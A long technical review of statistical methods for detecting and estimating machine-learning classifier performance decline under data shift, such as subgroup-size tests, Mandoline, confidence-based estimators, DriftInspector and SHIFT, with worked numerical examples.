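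Mistakes outside every weak subgroup are easy to overlook because the finder's high coverage is measured on old mistakes. In half of the Adult data, the weak subgroups contain about 94% of the 1,089 old mistakes, leaving about 62 outside. Even if the occupation whose pay rose was outside every weak subgroup, it would barely have lowered that percentage, since the classifier used to be right about 95% of its members.

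Input shift alone can also add mistakes outside the weak subgroups. Suppose one subgroup contains a quarter of the data and has an error rate of 2%, and another contains a quarter and has a rate of 12%. Neither is weak, because both rates are below the overall 14.9%. If 20% of all records move from the first subgroup to the second, the overall error rate rises by two points while the share of records in each weak subgroup stays the same. The overall rate rises because the new records have a higher error rate than the ones they replace, even though that rate is still below average.

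Ackerman and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method ignores changes in features that no weak subgroup uses. They argue that such features matter less if they have little effect on the classifier's performance, and that correlated features may reveal the change anyway. The first point is reasonable, but the analyst can check a feature's effect on performance only in D1, and a feature unrelated to mistakes there may explain most of the mistakes in the new dataset.

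### Growth that does no harm

The 2021 rule can also fail in the opposite way, by reporting drift when errors have not risen. Suppose one weak subgroup has an error rate of 25% and another has a rate of 50%, and each makes up 10% of D1. In D2, the first makes up 15% and the second 5%, so the overall error rate falls by 1.25 percentage points. With 7,326 records in each dataset, the first subgroup's growth is easily significant, and the rule reports drift. A hospital could cause this by sending its most difficult cases to a specialist center and accepting more cases of moderate difficulty.

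An easy fix would be to weight each subgroup's change in size by its error rate and require that growth outweigh shrinkage. The weights would have to account for overlap between subgroups, and the result would still be valid only if the old error rates apply.

Target values can also become easier to predict. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of tabular datasets for testing models on later data, uses disagreement among several neural networks as a proxy for shift and plots errors over time against it. In the datasets on home insurance and housing prices, errors rose along with the shift. In some others, performance seemed to improve as the data shifted. The paper attributes this to less noise in the target values and adds that a model trained on the newer data would have done better still. In such a case, an alarm for rising errors would be false but could still be a good reason to retrain.

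### What silence and an alarm justify

If the test raises no alarm, the analyst can report that she found no clear growth in the weak subgroups on her list, and how much growth she might have missed. With 187 subgroups and 7,326 records in each dataset, if a subgroup makes up 10% of the records in both, its true share could still have grown by up to 1.7 percentage points, after correcting for the number of tests. That would add about 0.4 points to the overall error rate if error rates within subgroups are fixed, or about 11 points if the mix of errors is fixed. She cannot conclude that the classifier is as accurate as before unless she has separate reasons to believe that the relation between inputs and answers is stable and that the old error rates still apply to the new records.

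After an alarm, she can say that at least one weak subgroup makes up a different share of the new data than of the reference data, or a larger share if she used the one-sided test. She can also name the subgroups whose changes remained significant after the correction. She can add that the classifier probably makes more mistakes *if* the error rates inside and outside those subgroups have stayed the same and no other change offsets the subgroups' growth.

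How much either result should change her mind depends on how often each kind of change happens. The following numbers are invented, for 1,000 comparisons with a one-sided test:

| What has happened | Comparisons | Alarms | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More mistakes, with a shift in the inputs | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| More mistakes, with the same inputs | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| No more mistakes, with a shift in the inputs | 300 | 180 | 120 |
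| No change | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Before the test, the chance that the classifier has become less accurate is 20%. After an alarm, it is 95 out of 300, or 32%. If there is no alarm, it is 105 out of 700, or 15%. If more data enabled the test to catch all 100 harmful input shifts, the chance when there is no alarm would fall only to about 14%, because the test would still miss the 95 cases in which the classifier became less accurate but the inputs did not change.

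## Estimating the new error rate without target values

A hospital that knows which subgroups have grown still doesn't know how many more mistakes its classifier makes. Several methods estimate the new error rate from the inputs of D2, or test directly for a rise in it. They all assume that what the analyst learned about mistakes in D1 still holds in some form in D2, because the analyst cannot detect pure concept shift from inputs alone.

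### Reweighting by subgroup

Suppose the analyst divides the inputs into cells that do not overlap, so that every record belongs to exactly one. She measures each cell's error rate in D1 and its share of D2. Then

estimated new error rate = Σ (cell's share of D2) · (cell's error rate in D1)

This extends the weighted average for one subgroup to any number of cells. It is the same as averaging the errors in the reference dataset with each record weighted by its cell's new share divided by its old share. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

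The overlapping subgroups A and B from the earlier counterexample divide the examples into four cells: those in both subgroups, only in A, only in B, and in neither. Reweighting these cells gives the correct new error rate of 14.0%, even though both subgroups grew.

The number of cells can double with every rule, so 20 overlapping rules can create more than a million cells, most with few or no reference records. A cell with no reference records has no error rate to use. If a cell has 7 of the 7,326 reference records but makes up 5% of D2, each of those seven records gets a weight of about 52, and one extra mistake among them raises the estimated error rate by 0.7 percentage points.

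### Mandoline

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, avoid treating every cell separately. Their user writes slicing functions, which are short yes/no rules such as "the image is blurry" or "the comment contains the word *man*". Rules for weak subgroups can serve the same purpose. Each reference record then gets the weight

w = C · exp( Σ δᵢ gᵢ + Σ δᵢⱼ gᵢ gⱼ )

Here gᵢ is 1 if the record satisfies rule i and −1 if it does not, and C makes the weights average 1. The second sum covers only the pairs of rules that the user lists as related. The method chooses the numbers δ so that the weighted reference data resembles D2 as closely as possible. At the best fit, the same share of records satisfies each rule in both datasets, and each listed pair of rules agrees equally often in both. With 20 rules, the method fits at most 30 numbers instead of a million.

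The estimate depends on which pairs the user lists. If she does not list A and B as a pair, the method estimates an error rate of 16.4%, so it predicts a rise when the true rate fell to 14.0%. If she lists them, the estimate is exactly right. But Chen and colleagues allow each rule only one partner, so the method cannot represent most of the overlap among 187 weak subgroups.

Mandoline also corrects for unreliable rules. A keyword rule for comments about men will miss some of them and wrongly select some comments that aren't about men. The user specifies how likely the property is to be present when the rule selects a comment and when it doesn't, and the method averages over the property being present or absent. A rule such as "age 33 to 64" needs no correction unless the ages are wrong.

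The estimate depends on two assumptions: there is no concept shift, and the rules capture every change in the inputs that affects the error rate. Weak subgroups often fail to meet the second assumption because a finder selects them for high error rates, not for their tendency to change. For instance, they miss the errors added when records move between two regions that are not weak. An analyst who wants an estimate should therefore add rules for regions where the classifier does well and for features she expects to shift.

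Chen and colleagues reported that Mandoline's estimates had errors up to three times smaller than those of standard importance weighting, which compares all the features at once. That figure comes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which they raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30%. One network's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%, and Mandoline's estimate was off by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.53 for the best standard method. But Mandoline's only rule was "blurry", which described exactly what the researchers had changed. On a set of online comments, where they changed how often comments mentioned eight identity groups, Mandoline was off by 0.12 points and the best standard method by 0.03.

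A harder test used eight language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The new sentences came from many more genres than the reference sentences. Mandoline's estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the best standard method and 6.2 for assuming no change. The rules sorted sentences by the model's prediction and uncertainty, so the result is only weak evidence about human-readable subgroups.

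Another experiment shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of rules. Chen and colleagues estimated accuracy on a dataset built to mislead models that rely on shared words. With one rule for shared words, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. More rules cut the error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a standard weighting method as a rule cut it to 0.6. The researchers knew the true accuracy when they compared these sets of rules, but an analyst without target values could not have known which set to trust.

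### When the data pipeline is at fault

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) needs no user-written rules and allows the target values and a few features to shift together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the inputs may have changed only because a computer system now records them wrongly.

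One example is a classifier that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, users become less active. In another, a failed join between two database tables sets the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. In both, more users appear inactive, but in the second, many of them are actually active and unlikely to cancel, so the old error rate for inactive users no longer applies.

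The researchers estimated the classifier's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many cancellations it finds with how often its warnings are right. The average errors of the estimates were:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

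Optimal transport pairs each new record with a reference record and uses that record's target value. This works if the users are the same and only their recorded features have changed, but it is badly wrong if the users themselves have changed. Importance weighting is instead unreliable when only the features have changed, and it did worse than no correction after the failed join.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the labeled reference data, for example by setting the same features to zero, and then reweighting the data to account for any change in the users. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but engineers must know which fault occurred. Anyone who finds that a weak subgroup has grown should check for such faults before estimating the new error rate.

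### Using the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers can report a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. The confidence is calibrated if 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. In that case, the average confidence equals the accuracy, so

estimated new error rate = 1 − average confidence on D2

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the confidence is calibrated on the new data. They also give an interval for it, based on how much the number of correct predictions can vary when each prediction's probability of being correct equals its confidence. For 500 predictions that all have a confidence of 0.9, the error rate will usually be between about 7% and 13%.

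Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference records below it equals the reference error rate. The share of new records below that threshold is the estimated error rate for the new dataset. The confidence need not be calibrated, because only the ranking of records matters.

But ATC can exaggerate a change in the error rate. Suppose 80% of reference records have a confidence near 0.95 and 20% have one near 0.65, and both values are calibrated. The error rate is 11%, so ATC sets its threshold to put 11% of the records below it, which is 55% of the less certain ones. If the less certain records grow to 40% of the data, the true error rate is 17%, but ATC estimates 22%.

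Kivimäki and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with two features. They raised the share of hard records from 20% to 60% in steps and estimated the accuracy of seven types of classifier from batches of 500. The method in the table's second row subtracts the drop in average confidence from the old accuracy, which cancels out any constant overconfidence. These are the average errors in percentage points, after calibration on reference data:

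| Method | Classes separated by a straight line | Classes separated by a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Difference in average confidence | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| ATC | 4.9 | 12.6 |

About one point of each error is unavoidable, because accuracy measured on 500 records varies that much by chance. Two classifiers that were too simple for the circle caused most of the large errors in average confidence. Under the strongest shift, their accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and average confidence was off by 15 points for one and 27 for the other. For the remaining five classifiers, it was within 1.5 points of the new accuracy.

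These failures occurred under pure input shift, so a classifier can lose calibration even when the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose half the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are for easy records, of which 95% are classified correctly, and half are for hard records, of which 65% are. If the hard records grow to four fifths of the group, only 71% of the predictions are correct, but their confidence is still 0.8. The same problem arises inside a weak subgroup when its mix of records changes.

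Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* by combining confidence with importance weighting. Their method, PAPE, gives more weight to reference records that resemble the new data, recalibrates the confidence on the weighted records and then averages it. In tests on more than 900 dataset-model combinations using US census data, PAPE gave better estimates than the other methods they tried. Kivimäki (2025) adds in his slides, *Confidence-based monitoring*, that PAPE may fail under concept shift or when new inputs lie outside the range of the reference data.

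Research from 2026 still depends on these conditions. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) calibrates a safety classifier separately for each category it predicts, and warns that drift can undo the calibration. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates the accuracy of image classifiers, but only under input shift.

### Disagreement between models

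A classifier can be confident and wrong about inputs unlike any in the reference data. Disagreement methods look for such inputs by comparing the classifier with others that fit the reference data about equally well. The classifiers should agree on inputs for which the reference data determines the answer, but they can disagree on others.

Detectron, a 2023 method by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, trains new versions of the classifier to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on D2. It raises an alarm if the new versions disagree with the original more often on D2 than on held-out reference data. CALD, the detector in the comparison of 15 methods, uses a similar idea.

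D3M, a method by Nguyen and colleagues for detecting failures without labels, avoids this retraining. It learns a range of plausible final layers for a neural network instead of a single one. It then draws many versions from this range and records the largest share of predictions on which any one version disagrees with the main classifier. Repeating this on batches of held-out reference data shows how large that share normally gets. A new batch raises an alarm if its share is higher than, for example, 90% of the reference values.

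Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The table gives the percentage of batches in which each method detected the shift:

| New data | D3M, 10 records | Detectron, 10 records | D3M, 50 records | Detectron, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38 | 24 | 69 | 82 |
| A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 40 | 37 | 74 | 83 |
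| Tissue images from another hospital | 89 | 97 | 99 | 96 |

These batches are so small that a weak subgroup with 10% of the reference data would have to make up nearly a fifth of 50 new records before a one-sided test at the same level detected its growth. But D3M's results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for the heart patients in batches of 50. On hospital records from later years, where accuracy hardly changed, D3M rarely raised an alarm.

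Disagreement can signal a problem, but it doesn't measure the error rate, and it misses mistakes that all the plausible versions share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined such mistakes with pairs of probes, which are simple classifiers. The better probe's confidence margin identified mistakes more reliably than a score that combined both probes. The combined score was still the safer choice because it clearly beat the weaker probe, and without target values nobody can tell which probe is better.

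### Predicting the errors

The analyst can also train a second model to predict the first model's error. Amoukou and colleagues do this and track the share of records flagged for a high predicted error. Their assumption, described earlier, about flagged records whose actual error is low gives a lower bound on the share of new records that are flagged and have a high actual error. They raise an alarm when this bound, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds the corresponding share of D1.

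The method can work even when the second model predicts errors poorly. On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, that model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two versions had different sets of shifts to detect. For each version, a shift counted as harmful if the same test would have detected it with target values.

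An experiment with face photographs shows that this approach is close to tracking weak subgroups. The classifier did badly on men with blond hair, and the researchers made such photographs more common. Tracking the flagged share worked nearly as well as tracking the true errors, although the researchers gave the second model no labels for hair or sex.

The method did less well on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each US state and Puerto Rico on 2014 data, then applied each one to the other regions over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. It may have missed shifts partly because the researchers counted any rise in the error rate, however small, as harmful. Concept shift probably also contributed, since it often causes much of the performance loss when an income classifier is moved between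 states.

A second model trained on labels from other datasets may be worse than no second model. In the study of shared mistakes, a detector trained on related datasets scored 0.657, while a simple margin score that used no labels scored 0.773, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The suitability filter

The methods above that give an alarm assume that the classifier is sound unless there is evidence otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead takes as its null hypothesis that accuracy is lower on the new data than on the reference data by more than a margin m. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the filter labels the classifier suitable. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", which can mean either that the classifier does worse or that there is too little data.

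The filter computes twelve signals from the classifier's output for each record, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers. A logistic regression, trained on separate labeled reference records, uses these signals to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct. The filter then compares the two datasets' average probabilities.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated on both datasets. If they are not, the analyst can correct the margin with a small labeled sample of new data:

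m′ = m + (overestimate of accuracy on D1) − (overestimate of accuracy on D2)

For example, suppose she accepts a drop of three points, and the filter overestimates accuracy by one point on D1 and by four on D2. The corrected margin is zero, so the filter may report "suitable" only if it can rule out any drop in *estimated* accuracy. Pouget and colleagues did not use this correction in their main experiments.

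On satellite images of land use, they ran nearly 29,000 comparisons with a margin of zero. The filter never reported "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 comparisons where accuracy had fallen by more than three points. When accuracy had risen by more than three points, it reported "suitable" at least 80% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the comparisons reuse 46 groups of images and three trained networks, so they are far from 29,000 independent tests. The filter is also not designed for label shift, such as a disease becoming more common.

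This is the right kind of test for a hospital deciding whether to start using a device. With too few records, a drift test may fail to raise an alarm, whereas the filter can give a favorable result only by chance.

### Choosing a method

All the methods in the table use the inputs of D2 and no target values from it, apart from the filter's optional correction.

| Method | What else it needs | Main assumption | Output | Names the subgroup? |
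|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-subgroup sizes | Rules from D1 | Old error rates still apply inside and outside the subgroups | Alarm | Yes |
| Mandoline | Labeled D1 and rules that capture the shift | No concept shift, and no relevant change outside the rules | Estimate | Yes |
| Average confidence | Calibrated confidence | Confidence stays calibrated on D2 | Estimate with an interval | No |
| ATC | Confidence and labeled D1 | The share below the threshold still matches the error rate | Estimate | No |
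| PAPE | Confidence and labeled D1 | Input shift within the reference range | Estimate | No |
| Detectron | Training data and retraining | Harmful shifts make the classifier easier to contradict | Alarm | No |
| D3M | A network with a special final layer | Plausible versions disagree more after harmful shifts | Alarm | No |
| Error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues | Labeled D1 to train a second model | Flagged records with a low error do not become more common | Alarm, valid at any time | No |
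| Suitability filter | Classifier scores and labeled D1 | Predicted correctness stays calibrated | "Suitable" or "inconclusive" | No |

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) divides an estimated change in performance among the features, though not among subgroups. Averaging the confidence within each weak subgroup is simpler and gives an estimated error rate for each one. The analyst should first calibrate the confidence separately within each subgroup, since a classifier can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident where it errs most.

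If the classifier's confidence is well calibrated and the aim is to estimate the error rate as a number, PAPE or average confidence is a better starting point than subgroup sizes. Subgroup sizes are the better choice when the classifier provides no confidence, such as a purchased medical device that outputs only "tumor" or "no tumor"; when the subgroups depend on information that the classifier never receives, such as the model of the scanner; or when the people who must act on the result need a reason they can check. For example, a radiologist who is told that "patients over 70 scanned on the old machine have doubled" knows which scans to examine.

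Comparing subgroup sizes also does not require running the classifier on the new data. If the vendor publishes the rules that define the weak subgroups, a hospital considering a device can count how many of its patients fall into them before installing it.

When both approaches are possible, a disagreement between them can help decide which records to label first. For example, if average confidence has not changed but an error-prone subgroup has grown by half, the classifier may be overconfident in that subgroup, so labelling should start there.

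## Comparing subgroup errors once target values arrive

Once some of the new records have target values, the analyst can count mistakes instead of inferring them from subgroup sizes. For each subgroup, she compares the error rates in D1 and D2. The two-proportion z test used for shares works here too, but each proportion is now the number of mistakes divided by the number of labeled records in the subgroup.

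Suppose she has target values for 400 members of the running example's subgroup in each dataset, and the classifier gets 140 of the old ones and 176 of the new ones wrong. The subgroup's error rate has risen from 35% in D1 to 44% in the new dataset. z is about 2.6, the two-sided p-value is 0.009, and the 95% interval for the rise runs from 2 to 16 percentage points. Unlike a comparison of subgroup sizes, this test can detect concept shift.

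A gap in accuracy between a subgroup and the rest of the same dataset is evidence of a weakness but not of a change, because the gap may have existed since training. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, measured such gaps for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered 22,281 test images into 15 subgroups, with accuracies from 61% to 92%, and 11 of the 15 differed significantly from the rest of the dataset.

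The same study shows why one error rate per subgroup may not be enough. Across all test images, the classifier detected 47% of enlarged hearts and cleared 94% of the other patients. If 15% of patients have an enlarged heart, the classifier is wrong about 13% of the time. If the condition becomes twice as common, the classifier is wrong about 20% of the time, although it detects and clears the same fractions of patients. An analyst who compares the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately can distinguish this change from a classifier that has become worse at reading the images.

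### Weak subgroups seem to improve

Subgroups chosen for their high error rates tend to do better in new data even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. The paper adds that groups with extreme averages also move back toward the overall average.

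In the earlier example of 1,000 subgroups with 50 people each and a true error rate of 15%, about 30 subgroups look weak by chance. Their average error rate is about 27% in D1 but will be about 15% in D2, so an analyst could easily believe that the classifier had improved by 12 points.

The bias is more dangerous when it hides a real increase in error. Suppose a subgroup's true error rate rises from 35% to 45%, but selection has inflated the reference estimate to 40%. With 376 labeled records from each dataset, the two-sided test would detect the rise about 80% of the time with the correct baseline, but only about 28% of the time with the inflated one.

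The baseline must therefore come from the held-out reference sample. Some bias can remain, because the analyst keeps only the subgroups that still look weak in that sample. For example, if a subgroup's true error rate is 25%, the overall rate is 15% and the held-out sample contains 90 of the subgroup's members, the analyst keeps it about 80% of the time. When it is kept, its held-out error rate averages about 26.6%. With plenty of reference data, the analyst can avoid this bias by using separate parts of D1 to find the subgroups, confirm them and measure the baseline.

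*Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses the same problem in randomized experiments, where it is called the winner's curse. An experimenter who picks the treatment with the best measured result usually overestimates that treatment's true effect. Similarly, an analyst who searches two labeled datasets for the subgroup with the largest rise in errors usually overestimates that rise, which will probably be smaller in a third dataset.

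*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that models often do badly on a discovered group but not on every record that fits its description. If the analyst names a cluster "blurry scans" and then collects every blurry scan in D2, she is comparing two different groups. She should assign records to the cluster by the same procedure in both datasets.

### How many labels to collect

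The analyst needs about 376 labeled records from the subgroup in each dataset to detect a rise in its error rate from 35% to 45% with 80% power, using a two-sided test at 0.05. A one-sided test for a rise needs about 296. With the two-sided test, a smaller rise from 35% to 40% requires about 1,470 records per dataset, and a rise to 50% requires 170.

The subgroup's rule uses only input features, so she can pick out the members first and label only those. If she labeled records at random and the subgroup made up 10% of D2, she would have to label about 3,760 to get 376 members. After correcting for 20 subgroups, she needs about 716 labeled records per subgroup, though a record that belongs to several subgroups counts toward each of them.

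As when comparing subgroup sizes, a small reference sample limits the test. With 300 held-out members of the subgroup, she needs roughly 480 new labeled members to detect the rise from 35% to 45% with 80% power. With fewer than about 180 held-out members, no number of new labels is enough to reach that power.

The first target values to arrive can also be unrepresentative. A loan that defaults in its third month gets a target value years before one that the borrower repays on schedule, so early results can overstate the share of loans that default. Leest and colleagues faced this problem because their data included recent loans only if they had resolved early. To limit the bias, they drew their test batches only from the first 24 months after the training period.

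### Why some labels must come from outside

If only the subgroup that caused the alarm is labeled, a rise in error elsewhere in D2 will go undetected. Such a rise can have a large effect. If the subgroup makes up 15% of D2, an increase from 12.7% to 20% in the error rate of the other 85% would add 6.2 points to the overall error rate. Labels from outside the subgroup are also needed to tell whether a rise is specific to the subgroup or has happened everywhere.

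Suppose the analyst labels 400 records inside the subgroup and 600 outside, and finds 160 mistakes inside (40%) and 90 outside (15%). Dividing all 250 mistakes by 1,000 gives 25%, which is far too high because she deliberately labeled too many difficult records. She has to weight each group by its share of D2:

0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 15% = 18.75%

The 95% interval is about 16.2% to 21.3%, so the overall rate has probably risen from the reference rate of 14.9%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have estimated the overall rate slightly more precisely but would have included only about 150 members of the subgroup.

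If the analyst wants only the overall rate, she can do better than random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the new records into groups and selects records to label from each group in proportion to its size. Within each group, it favors records whose classifier scores suggest a mistake, then gives those records less weight to keep the estimate unbiased.

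On a credit default dataset with 500 labels, combining grouping with score-based selection was 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling, so random sampling would have needed about 42% more labels for the same precision. Grouping alone had an efficiency of 1.11, and score-based selection alone had 1.02. On MNIST, where the classifier got only 1% of the digits wrong, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels. On another collection of digits with 80 labels, though, score-based selection alone was more efficient than the combined method (3.44 against 2.20).

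These gains depend on how well the scores identify the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a new kind of record, the method will rarely select those records, and the few it selects will carry very large weights. An analyst who suspects concept shift should therefore reserve part of the budget for records chosen at random.

### How large a decline to test for

In their 2025 paper on digital health, Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should define such comparisons in advance as formal tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose first testing whether the data has changed, then testing whether performance has declined, and finally looking for the affected patients.

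The performance test's null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ. A separate test checks whether accuracy has dropped below a fixed minimum, which is useful when a regulator or contract specifies one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) also uses a fixed target, and develops tests and bounds for a collection of subgroups from one held-out dataset.

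The tolerance plays the same role as the margin in the test of subgroup sizes, and it greatly raises the number of labels needed. Suppose a subgroup's true error rate rises from 35% to 45%. Detecting that the rise exceeds a tolerance of five points takes about 1,170 labeled records per dataset, while a one-sided test for any rise takes 296.

As Dolin and colleagues formulate it, this test is not particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance, although they write that it is. The null hypothesis is that performance has held up, so a hospital with ten labeled records would almost never reject it. To demonstrate sustained performance, the hospital has to reverse the hypotheses, as the suitability filter does.

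They also propose comparing the joint distribution of inputs and correctness, which is how often each kind of record occurs with a right or wrong prediction. This can reveal that the error rate has risen in one group and fallen by the same amount in another. But the test can also reject its null hypothesis when only the inputs have changed. Comparing error rates within subgroups is easier to interpret.

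### Monitoring every common subgroup with DriftInspector

Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues present DriftInspector in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*. As target values arrive, the method tracks the classifier's accuracy in every subgroup above a minimum size in the training data, not just in weak subgroups. With a minimum of 1%, this gives 192,099 subgroups for the Adult dataset. Because the method selects subgroups by size, not by error rate, regression to the mean does not distort the baseline. It can also detect a decline in a subgroup where the classifier used to do well, which a list of weak subgroups would miss.

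For a subgroup with a correct and b wrong predictions, the method represents the uncertainty about its accuracy by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. The mean and variance are

μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

v = μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + 3)

Adding one to each count keeps the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few records. The test statistic compares a reference window R with the current window C:

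t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(v_R + v_C)

DriftInspector raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 for any subgroup, which is a strict threshold. If the error rate rises from 35% to 45% among 376 labeled records in each window, t is only about 2.8. Detecting such a rise 80% of the time would take roughly 1,600 records per window.

Giobergia and colleagues chose the threshold of 5 because it worked well in their experiments on Adult. It is close to the Bonferroni threshold, which is about 5.15 for 192,099 two-sided tests at an overall level of 0.05. For a much shorter list of subgroups, 5 would be unnecessarily strict.

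To test the method, the researchers split half of Adult into 30 batches. In each experiment, they picked a subgroup at random and flipped the target values of some of its members, starting gradually in batch 11 and reaching full strength in batch 21. They ran an equal number of experiments without any flips. Seven other detectors monitored the classifier's performance on the dataset as a whole. The best of these on Adult was DDM, which watches for a rise in the overall error rate:

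| Adult | DriftInspector | DDM |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Changes missed | 14.6% | 25.3% |
| False alarms | 1.6% | 1.8% |

DriftInspector's advantage came from small subgroups, since most methods detected the change almost every time when the altered subgroup made up at least 10% of the data. On CelebA, where the researchers blurred photographs instead of flipping target values, DriftInspector's F1 score was 0.99, compared with 0.89 for DDM.

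These results probably make DriftInspector look better than it is. For them, the researchers injected every change into a subgroup defined by the same kind of rule that the method monitors, and they used a threshold suited to Adult when reporting results on Adult. On LED, an artificial dataset where the change affected all records, the method raised false alarms in 45% of runs and missed 56% of the changes, though most competing methods also did badly there.

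An alarm also does not clearly identify a single subgroup. In an example from CelebA, the altered group ranked 17th by t, and many of the groups above it were subsets of it. Someone has to work out that these heavily overlapping rules describe a single change.

### Finding out where and why with SHIFT

A subgroup's error rate can rise because its members have changed or because the relation between inputs and target values has. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, introduce SHIFT, a method that tests for the two causes separately. Let Z₀(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong about input x under the old relation, and Z₁(x) the probability under the new one. For a subgroup A,

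change in A's error rate = (average Z₀ in D2 − average Z₀ in D1) + average of (Z₁ − Z₀) in D2

with all averages taken over members of A. The part in the first parentheses comes from input shift, and the rest comes from concept shift, which the paper calls outcome shift.

In an earlier example, the two halves of a subgroup had error rates of 5% and 65%, for an average of 35%. Suppose the difficult part grows from half to four fifths of the subgroup, and the error rate in the easy part rises from 5% to 15%. The subgroup's error rate is now 55%. Input shift accounts for 18 points of the 20-point rise, and concept shift for the other two.

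The user chooses a minimum subgroup size ε and a tolerance τ. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses:

- In every subgroup that makes up at least ε of both datasets, input shift has raised the error rate by no more than τ.
- In every such subgroup, concept shift has raised the error rate by no more than τ.

Rejecting either one means that at least one large enough subgroup has declined by a large enough amount. Unlike the 2021 method, SHIFT does not measure a subgroup's growth directly. If a weak subgroup doubles in size but keeps the same mix of members, its error rate stays the same. The growth affects SHIFT's result only if it raises the error rate of a larger group containing the subgroup.

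No one can check every possible subgroup, so SHIFT splits the data. On one part, it trains models to estimate the error probabilities and uses them to select records whose error rate seems to have risen by more than τ. On the other part, it tests only that candidate group, after correcting for bias from the estimated models. Because the search and the test use separate data, the search cannot inflate the result, as with the held-out reference sample. If the candidate group is poorly chosen, however, the test can miss a real decline in performance.

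Singh and colleagues compared SHIFT with MMD and with KCI, another test based on the similarity between records. They used simulated data with ten features and 8,000 records from each source. The shift affected only one subgroup. The table gives the fraction of simulated datasets in which each method detected it:

| Type of shift | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
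| Input shift | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

SHIFT did better in both cases, but it still missed the concept shift in 44% of the datasets, even with thousands of labeled records. The comparison also rests on few simulations. The paper reports 25, but a rate of 0.94 is impossible with 25 datasets, though it would be possible with 50.

After a rejection, SHIFT looks for features that could explain the decline. It tests the null hypothesis that a change in a given set of features is enough to explain it, and flags the set if the test fails to reject. With little data, the test can rarely reject, so SHIFT may flag many wrong explanations. The flagged features are therefore suggestions for a person to investigate.

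In one case study, the researchers moved a model from Nebraska to Louisiana. The model predicts whether people have public health insurance, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average. Accuracy fell by 19.4 points in a subgroup with about half of the people in Louisiana, and SHIFT flagged demographic features as a possible explanation.

The model in the other case study predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. The researchers moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with low incomes or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. If the subgroup was about equally common at both hospitals, it accounted for essentially the whole decline.

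SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both input shift and concept shift. Singh and colleagues note that this combination can mean that a feature's definition has changed. They investigated and found that the two hospitals extracted the number of visits differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for harm from input shift was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the test had helped them find a real fault, though it does not prove that the harm was gone.

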